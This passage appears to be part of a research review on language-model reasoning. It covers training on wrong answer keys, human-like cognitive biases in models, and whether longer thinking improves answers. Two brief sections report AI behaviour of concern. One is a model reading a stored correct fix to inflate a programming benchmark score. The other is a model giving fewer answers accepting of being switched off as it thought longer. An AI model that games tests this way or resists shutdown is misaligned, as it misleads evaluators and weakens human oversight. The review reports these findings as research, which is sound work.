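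Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the experiment on different grounds. They looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4% of labels that were correct. This left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

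Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered its score by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American competition. Training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang gave the models several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the base model, while the one trained on correct labels scored higher than the base model.

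During training, the model received about two and a half times as much reward when trained on wrong labels as on correct ones. The wrong labels were its own earlier mistakes, so it easily produced them again. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the errors a model already tends to make and the model stops exploring alternatives.

Models trained on wrong labels also wrote solutions that were 5% to 24% shorter. On the AIME problems, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Similarly, Xing and colleagues found that their models often skipped the thinking after training on popular tweets. In both cases the bad data lowered thinking effort as well as accuracy, so someone who noticed only the quick, careless answers might blame speed for a problem that began in the data. Neither experiment shows how much of the lost accuracy came from thinking less.

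The two groups' results differ less than their papers suggest. Training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered MATH-500 scores by 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9 points in Zhu and Kang's. The correct labels mixed into the original set, 16% of the total, probably explain only part of this difference. When Zhu and Kang tried mixtures, they found a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with all wrong labels. If the loss grows steadily in between, having 16% correct labels would reduce it by about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also changed the model's parameters by larger amounts at each update, which could have made wrong labels more harmful.

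Both sets of results suggest that wrong labels do not teach a model to reason. At best, they get it to use abilities it already has and to present its answers properly. Other researchers had drawn a more practical conclusion from such experiments, that developers need not worry much about the quality of their answer keys, and Zhu and Kang undermine that claim.

### Wrong answers the model already gives

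Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether it matters if the model can reach the wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with between 10% and 90% of the labels replaced. In one version, the replacements were strings the model was unlikely ever to produce, and in the other, they were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows its average score on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8.

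| Share of wrong labels | Wrong labels the model almost never gives | Wrong labels the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model's own mistakes were worse training labels in every row, as the formula predicts, although the gap was small between 30% and 70%. At 90%, training on them left the model worse than before.

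The first column also shows that the model needed little correct data for much of its gain. With 90% unreachable labels, it could learn from only about 80 of the 800 problems, yet it still scored more than 11 points above the untrained model. Some of that gain may come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly, which doesn't take many examples.

Training a model on labels it can match only by luck may do more harm than training it on labels it never matches. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, their model scored between 6.7 and 27.8 points lower after training than before. This may be because training strongly reinforces lucky guesses. If one attempt out of 16 matches the random number, the formula gives it an advantage of nearly +3.9.

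Yang and colleagues agree with Zhu and Kang that wrong labels do harm, but are more hopeful about repairing the damage. Early in training, their model improved even on problems with wrong labels, apparently because what it learned from the correctly labelled ones carried over. The team therefore replaced a problem's label with the model's most common answer if that answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were unreachable. Zhu and Kang had tried five other changes to the training method, also with half the labels wrong, and none made up the loss.

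This repair is a majority vote, so it could add a mistake to the answer key if the model makes that mistake consistently. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, the repair gained only 3.4 points, and the model barely got back to its starting score.

### Which errors do harm, and at what dose

Some training methods survive a surprising amount of error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones didn't. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With no reversals it reached 75.9%. Gupta and Joshi explain this with a measure of how much useful signal is left in the rewards:

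signal = 1 − (share of wrong answers that earn a reward) − (share of right answers that don't)

With 40% of rewards reversed, the signal is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Right answers still earn the reward more often than wrong ones, so the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50% the signal is zero, and Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing.

The measure assumes that errors are random. When the answer key contains the same mistakes the model makes, training rewards the same wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi argue that this difference explains why Lv and colleagues found so little harm while Zhu and Kang found so much. Random errors can also do harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

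Real answer keys contain many errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming test, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of graded mathematical steps. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong labels, although the harm was small when 10% were wrong.

Checkers can also reject right answers, usually because the format or notation differs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Training a model with those mistakes corrected raised its average score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another study they cover, tests that accepted some wrong programs did less harm. The tests inflated the model's score during training, but its accuracy on separate tests stayed about the same.

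Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Contamination makes any result for Qwen2.5-Math on older tests hard to interpret. The fine-tuning experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Chandra and colleagues found the same ranking of right, wrong and human-written solutions with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma as with the smaller one. However, they tested the effect of wholly flawed solutions only on the smaller one.

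The best evidence about larger models comes from another of Zhu and Kang's experiments, which also used real human mistakes. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of English questions that a model has to turn into database queries, checked the reference queries by hand, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original set and once on the corrected set, and tested them on a separate set that others had already corrected. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original set.

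So a bad answer key harmed even models far larger than those in the other experiments, although people, not the models, had made the errors. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and a model may misread them in the same way as the person who wrote the key. But 62% is a very high share of errors, and Zhu and Kang did not test a lower share on these models. It is still unknown how much a key with 5% or 10% errors would harm a model of that size.

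## Whether human reasoning errors persist in current models

The training experiments used errors that researchers had picked or planted. Psychologists have spent decades recording errors that people make unprompted, and a model that copies human reasoning should make them too. Because many people make these errors in the same direction, a model that averages over many writers would keep them.

Psychologists call a systematic error of this kind a cognitive bias. Three of them come up repeatedly in tests of language models.

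### Anchoring, framing and believable conclusions

In anchoring, a number pulls an estimate towards itself even when it is irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a criminal sentence. Those who threw a total of 3 chose 5.28 months on average, while those who threw a total of 9 chose 7.81 months.

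The framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same facts are described differently. In the classic experiment, people chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% when they were described in terms of deaths.

The third error is to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. The opposite mistake is to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is false, such as "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly."

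The evidence for such effects in people is strong. *CogBias* (2026), a study of language models, notes that meta-analyses have confirmed anchoring and framing, and that large replications have mostly supported the original experiments. Expertise, motivation and task format can change the results.

### Where a model's biases come from

A model might pick up a bias in pretraining or in fine-tuning, or partly by chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these causes using two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's fine-tuning data is Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

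To measure the effect of chance, they fine-tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some of the starting values. They then swapped the datasets, training OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again three times each. If the fine-tuning data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If pretraining caused them, each model should keep its own pattern of biases with either dataset.

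The group scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of each question. For example, they might ask a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

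Each model then had a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues measured how well these lists separated into two groups. On their main measure, 1 means two tight, separate groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Bias scores also varied with the random seed, slightly more than scores on a general knowledge test did.

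So pretraining shaped the biases more than fine-tuning data did, though 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped considerably. It is less clear that human errors in the pretraining text caused the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues leave open which features of pretraining matter.

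The base models showed very little bias. On one measure of belief bias, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, T5 rose to 0.50 and OLMo fell to −0.32. Most of the models still shifted in the same direction when Itzhak and colleagues swapped their fine-tuning data. The researchers infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out. But on this measure OLMo's tendency was the opposite of the human one, which is odd if the model got it by imitating people.

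In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) attribute biases in models' reasoning to pretraining data, model architecture and human raters. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the information can affect the answer regardless of the training text. Cleaning that text won't remove a bias caused by the architecture. Raters matter when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. They may prefer answers that share their own biases, and training then strengthens those biases in the model. In that case the model is still copying people, but from their judgements of its answers instead of from their writing.

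### How often models make these errors

In the largest study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, varied the details, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers matched the human bias. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rate. The highest came from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which few people would use for a serious decision. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well as o4-mini, at 17.9%.

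These percentages probably overstate how often models make human errors. Knipper and colleagues did not compare each question with a neutral version, so careless guesses count as bias. One question asked whether a casually dressed man, a formally dressed man or either of them was more likely to be a photographer. A model that picked at random would give a biased answer at least a third of the time.

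Some of the "biased" answers are also reasonable. In one example, the model has to decide which of two people is the therapist and which is the electrician. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. The study counts it as bias to choose the person in the shirt as the therapist. But clothes are evidence about someone's job, and the models' average score was worst on this type of question.

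Belief bias is easier to measure because logic determines which arguments are valid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments where logic and belief agree and on arguments where they conflict, and compared their accuracy. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
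|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when logic and belief conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. In the weakest models this looks very much like the human error. Llama 3.2 3B did worse than chance on the conflicting arguments, as one would expect if it mostly judged arguments by whether their conclusions sounded true. The strongest models had almost no gap. Neither size nor thinking guaranteed a small gap. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which writes a chain of thought, had a gap of 28 points, while a much smaller OpenAI model had a gap of less than one point.

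*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on such arguments, describes earlier work that traced the error inside a model. Some of the model's components computed what followed from the premises, while others encoded beliefs about the world and interfered with the result.

### Famous problems in disguise

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) write in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* that the latest commercial models "no longer exhibit the same bias-related errors" on classic tests of reasoning. They make this remark while reviewing earlier work and give no figures to support it. They also suspect that the models may simply recognise the problems. The classic tests are famous, and writing about them usually includes the right answer and an explanation of why so many people get it wrong.

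Avena and colleagues tested this by disguising well-known probability puzzles with new stories that kept each problem's structure. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the originals anyway, so the test did not fully separate reasoning from memory.

One puzzle disguised the Monty Hall problem and reversed its right answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. In the disguised version, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens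 another door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one, so the contestant should keep the original door.

Here the contestant should stay, but several models said to switch. If the first door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one, because it is the only sheep left. If the first door hides the car, he reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. So the first case is twice as likely as the second, and staying wins two times out of three.

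Here the models seem to have copied the experts' answer to a different problem, rather than the usual human mistake of thinking that switching makes no difference. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports similar behaviour on famous puzzles reworded to make the answer obvious. For instance, OpenAI's o1 reused reasoning from an original puzzle when that reasoning no longer applied.

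Avena and colleagues also tested models from eight companies on 20 counterintuitive probability problems and 50 standard textbook exercises, running each model with and without a chain of thought. The models averaged 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Models using a chain of thought generally did better on the counterintuitive problems. The researchers conclude that models have inherited flawed habits of reasoning from their training data, but they did not examine any training data. They also had no human scores for comparison, so the counterintuitive problems may just be harder.

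The researchers had stronger evidence that models copy bad reasoning from the prompt. Scores fell by 11% when the prompt included a wrong answer, by 7% when it also included a flawed argument the researchers wrote, and by 34% when the flawed argument came from another model's failed attempt. Using a chain of thought did not clearly protect against these drops.

### The Linda problem

The best-known test of probability judgement is about a woman named Linda, a philosophy graduate who campaigned against discrimination. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second option because it fits the description, but the second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

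Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses between listed options and reports probabilities instead of writing text, on an original problem of this type and an edited version. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 attempts and the edited version incorrectly in all 500. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%. The group then wrote 30 more scenarios, on which Jev chose the wrong answer 54% of the time. It was wrong every time on nine scenarios and right every time on eleven.

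The contrast suggests that Jev had learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule behind it. Imperatrice and colleagues say that this does not prove memorisation, and other results in the study are evidence against it. In all 500 attempts, Jev correctly answered nine trick questions, including three that the group had adapted. Jev can't write out its reasoning, so its failures are weak evidence about models that can.

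General-purpose models have done better. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations of the conjunction rule by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3 in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But even the models that passed this test, which psychologists made famous, gave inconsistent probabilities on another. An estimate should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases, and all five models broke that rule in 28% to 33% of cases.

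Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new character sketches to test newer models. One sketch described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and the models estimated the chance that he drives a truck for a living and the chance that he both drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Jhang asked the two questions separately so that the models could not compare the statements. On average across such sketches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its high setting) still correctly rated the combination as less likely than the job alone. The averages could hide mistakes on individual sketches, but memorization is unlikely to explain the good results because the sketches were so new.

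A model may make fewer reasoning errors than people and still be unreliable. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

### Whether thinking longer removes a bias

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive judgement, which slower thought can correct. If a chain of thought works the same way, a model that thinks for longer should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered each question ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

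Every vignette has a neutral version and one with a detail that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The model answers by choosing an option on a numbered scale. The bias score is

score = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, depending on which end of the scale the human bias favours. Suppose the scale has 11 options, people's answers would rise after a high number, and a model's average answer rises from 5.0 to 6.6. The score is then 1.6/10, or 0.16. A score of zero means the detail made no difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model the opposite way from people.

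The table gives the average for each bias. The last column shows whether the result was consistent enough across the five vignettes that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses | −0.336 | Yes |
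| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | Judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation went in the opposite direction in all seven, but with only five vignettes for each bias, Kraishan could reliably establish the reversal only for framing.

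Reasoning did not reduce the bias. Ignoring direction, the bias was 0.031 larger on average in the reasoning models than in similar models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the bias also did not reliably fall in any model as it wrote more.

Kraishan set thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but the models used far fewer, so the study tested longer thinking less thoroughly than the limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit above zero and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at every limit, so its results only compare a little thinking with none. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model wrote between about 1,300 and 1,600 on average and often exceeded the lowest limit. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the others were old by late 2026. The study therefore provides no evidence about a current model that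 writes tens of thousands of tokens.

This finding also conflicts with some earlier results. Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size. For example, QwQ-32B gave the biased answer 18% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason at length, gave it 40% of the time. The two findings may be compatible, because Knipper and colleagues counted only answers that fitted the human bias. A model that leaned the opposite way would have looked resistant. Thinking also helped with Avena and colleagues' probability puzzles, but those have answers that a model can work out, whereas a manager's decision about how much to spend on a project often has no such answer.

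Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering may have reduced anchoring more than thinking did. When Kraishan tried this, the anchoring score fell on all five vignettes, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and was not quite statistically significant.

Anchoring may depend heavily on whether the model can already recall the answer. Jhang asked models factual questions after showing them a random number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the number almost completely, so its estimates after the high number were more than twice those after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b the difference was about 3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also changed their estimates very little. But GPT-6.1 Sol could already recall many of the true values, and a model that can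 recall a fact doesn't need to estimate it from a random number. The managers' decisions in Kraishan's vignettes had no known answer for a model to recall.

Jev did show some anchoring when it had to judge a suitable sentence, a task with no fact to recall. Imperatrice and colleagues told it the total of two dice before giving it a shoplifting case. The sentence implied by its probabilities was 0.30 months longer after a 9 than after a 3, compared with 2.53 months longer for the legal professionals. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Jev's scale ran only from three to nine months.

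### What a reversed bias means

A model that reproduced people's choices would have positive scores, so Kraishan's framing result is evidence against simple copying, at least for those models. It isn't evidence of good reasoning, because a model that ignored the wording would score zero and these models scored far below that. Someone who checked only for human-like framing would find none and might wrongly conclude that wording had no effect.

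Loss aversion is a partial exception. Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who cared only about the average payoff would also score negatively on those vignettes. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters to the decision, and the large negative score may reflect sensible choices.

Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences may have pushed models past neutrality, because raters reward answers that seem rational. This is a hypothesis, and the study did not compare the same models before and after that training. The models may instead have copied advice from the many texts about framing and how to resist it. A model that overapplied such advice would show the opposite bias. That would still be copying, just as "switch" was a copied answer to the wrong puzzle.

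The direction of the framing effect can also depend on the scenario. Jev nearly always chose the certain outcome, but framing strongly affected the probabilities it reported. Describing outcomes as losses raised the probability it reported for the gamble by 34 points in the classic scenario, as it would for people, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited scenario. There was only one scenario of each kind, but the human pattern appeared in the classic one, which psychologists have published about for over forty years.

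Models can also produce human errors when asked to imitate a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models stand in for human participants on the Linda problem. On average, people rated the likelihood that Linda was a bank teller at 2.43 and the likelihood that she was a feminist bank teller at 3.38. DeepSeek V4-Flash gave 2.46 and 4.72, a gap more than twice as large as people's, while the older DeepSeek V3.1 gave 1.64 and 2.38, a smaller gap than people's. A model can evidently learn a human error well enough to exaggerate it, so a model that answers the Linda problem correctly may still have learned the error.

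## Whether more thinking time gives better answers

Many of the managers' decisions in Kraishan's bias study had no correct answer, so the study could not show whether thinking improved them. Other researchers have varied thinking effort on problems with a known best answer. Some found large gains from extra thinking, others found none, and a few found it made the answers worse.

### A decision with a known best answer

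*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated decisions in an automated laboratory. The model receives noisy measurements of a sample, such as a length of optical fibre, and chooses whether to accept it, reject it or keep working on it. Because the researchers wrote the rules that generate the samples, a program can calculate the exact probability p that a sample is good. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. Accepting therefore earns 2p − 1 points on average, apart from a tiny deduction for handling the sample.

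They scored each decision by its regret:

regret = value of the best choice − value of the model's choice

If p is 0.8, accepting is worth 0.6, so a model that rejects the sample has a regret of 0.6. A model that always makes the best choice has no regret, even if some of the samples it accepts turn out to be bad.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 over 1,200 samples when it answered immediately. With thinking at the lowest effort setting, its regret fell to 0.057. About 70% of this improvement came from avoiding one mistake. Without thinking, Haiku often asked to keep working on a sample when it should have accepted it because too little time was left. The model had to infer this from the cutoff and the length of each action.

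Medium and high effort produced no further detectable gain, although the researchers could not rule out changes of about 0.02. High effort cost over a third more per decision than low effort.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model than Haiku, had a regret of 0.062 at its fastest setting and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet without thinking did about as well as Haiku with thinking, though on different samples, so it may have had little room to improve. Barazandeh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

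### Harder problems

More thinking can greatly improve a model's answers to difficult mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising the model's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score on MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%. Its score did not fall on any of the eight tests compared, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

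When the model worked through programming tasks in many steps, its accuracy still improved overall, but less steadily, often levelling off or dipping at the middle settings. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) found something similar with an earlier DeepSeek model on 47 game-programming tasks. The model completed 7 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. A difference of one task is not evidence of harm, and the model passed more of the individual checks at maximum effort. But it used 37% more reasoning tokens than at high effort without completing more tasks.

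*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined which tasks models solved at each effort setting, as well as how many. On 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved.

The losses on those eight tasks may be due to chance rather than the extra thinking. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, and a model can sometimes fail a task it usually solves. When they ran a different set of programming tasks four times, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

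Sun and colleagues also found that high effort can raise a model's programming score without improving its reasoning. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, a project's saved history could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The higher score overstates how well the model can solve a new problem, although a user might still want a model that looks for existing solutions.

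Whether a model can reuse its earlier thinking also matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two versions of the software that connects it to the games. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns.

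| Thinking effort | Chosen notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, Astra needed high effort to do well, and it did worse with a little thinking than with none. With its reasoning preserved, effort hardly affected the score. So much of the apparent benefit of thinking harder on each turn may have come from making up for reasoning lost from earlier turns.

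Thinking less did not save money in the standard version either. A full run cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum effort. Sun and colleagues found a clearer example in GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Tasks that Luna solved at every setting took an average of 21.5 model calls with thinking switched off and 5.4 at low effort, and they cost more than four times as much without thinking. A model that acts without thinking may need many more actions, so switching thinking off may not be the fastest setting.

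### Answers that arrive too late

A laboratory can't always wait for a model to finish thinking. For instance, a chemical reaction may have to stop after 35 seconds. If the model misses the deadline, the system takes a preset action, and even a good answer then has no effect. In Barazandeh and colleagues' simulation, the preset action is to reject the sample.

With a 60-second limit, Haiku scored 0.123 points more per decision when it thought first than when it answered immediately. With a 2.1-second limit, the advantage was only 0.005. Half of its answers with thinking took longer than about 2.1 seconds, while almost all its immediate answers arrived in time.

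To measure the value of the answers lost to the deadline, the researchers recorded one immediate answer and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new samples, then applied the deadlines. At 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking answers were on time. These scored an average of 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample would have, while the late ones scored 0.251 points more.

Haiku sets how much thinking it does for each question, even in thinking mode. It used no thinking tokens for 96% of the answers that arrived on time. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.526 points on average, and none met the deadline.

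This makes a common way of estimating the benefit misleading. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 points more than the preset action on average, and half arrive on time. Multiplying the two figures suggests a gain of 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, while the system gains only 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. When all the answers are valid, the size of the error is

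overestimate = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. In the experiment, after allowing for differences between groups of samples, multiplication gave a predicted gain from thinking of 0.047 per decision at the 2.1-second deadline. The actual gain was 0.023, less than half of what Haiku gained by answering immediately.

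A repeat with 300 new samples confirmed that multiplication overstated the benefit. This time, however, thinking did slightly better than immediate answers, by a margin that could be chance, so it is uncertain which mode is better at that deadline. It is also unclear how much of the late answers' value came from thinking, because the samples that needed more thought may also have been ones where a good decision was worth more.

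In a smaller comparison of four Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking made the best choice on 88% of hard decisions, while Haiku and Sonnet without thinking did so on 17% to 28%. But Opus took a median of 7.8 seconds on hard decisions and 2.8 seconds on easy ones. With a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet without thinking gained the most across easy and hard decisions together, at 0.284 points per decision. Opus gained 0.047 with that deadline, but 0.454 if the system could wait for its answers.

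A model that thinks before answering is more likely to miss a deadline when the computer is busy. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on one chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. When the model thought first, the share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, while all the answers it gave immediately still arrived on time.

Live video games penalize delay in a similar way. In *LOLPlay* (2026), models carried out 36 tasks in League of Legends, a game that continues while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high, and its response time more than doubled between low and high. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Delay may not fully explain it either, because an OpenAI model called Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium but completed no more tasks.

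### When longer thinking makes the answer worse

Longer thinking can make a good answer arrive too late to be useful, and it can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to test for the second problem in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probability or a piece of irrelevant computer code, and has to work out how many fruits you have, which is always two.

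On the version with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no thinking, but only about 85% to 90% with its longest thinking. When the prompt contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models' chains of thought often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions.

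Gema and colleagues identified five ways that longer thinking did harm. Irrelevant details mainly distracted the Claude models. OpenAI's o-series models were less affected, but questions that resembled famous puzzles misled them. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models treated it as the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated solution. As with the disguised Monty Hall problem, they were using a method learned for another question, and longer thinking gave them more opportunity to apply it.

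Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours predicted grades best, but some models gave more weight to sleep and stress when they thought for longer. Showing the models examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. In their longest attempts at logic puzzles where each clue rules out some arrangements, models often tried every possibility and doubted sound deductions.

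The remaining problem involved a stated attitude rather than accuracy. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little thinking and 47% of the time with more. Most models showed no such trend, and Sonnet's answers often included doubts about whether the stated preference was real.

The researchers chose these tasks because they might produce the effect, so the results don't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, they found that accuracy stayed high with longer thinking. The models also date from 2025.

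### Does length cause the errors?

A model that gets stuck on a problem may write more and still answer wrongly, so getting stuck might explain both the length and the error. Comparing easy questions with hard ones wouldn't rule this out, and comparing several attempts at one question would only partly do so, since a model can get stuck on one attempt and not on the next.

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% is open to this objection. Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to think. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When they instead told the model how much to think, the fall did not appear.

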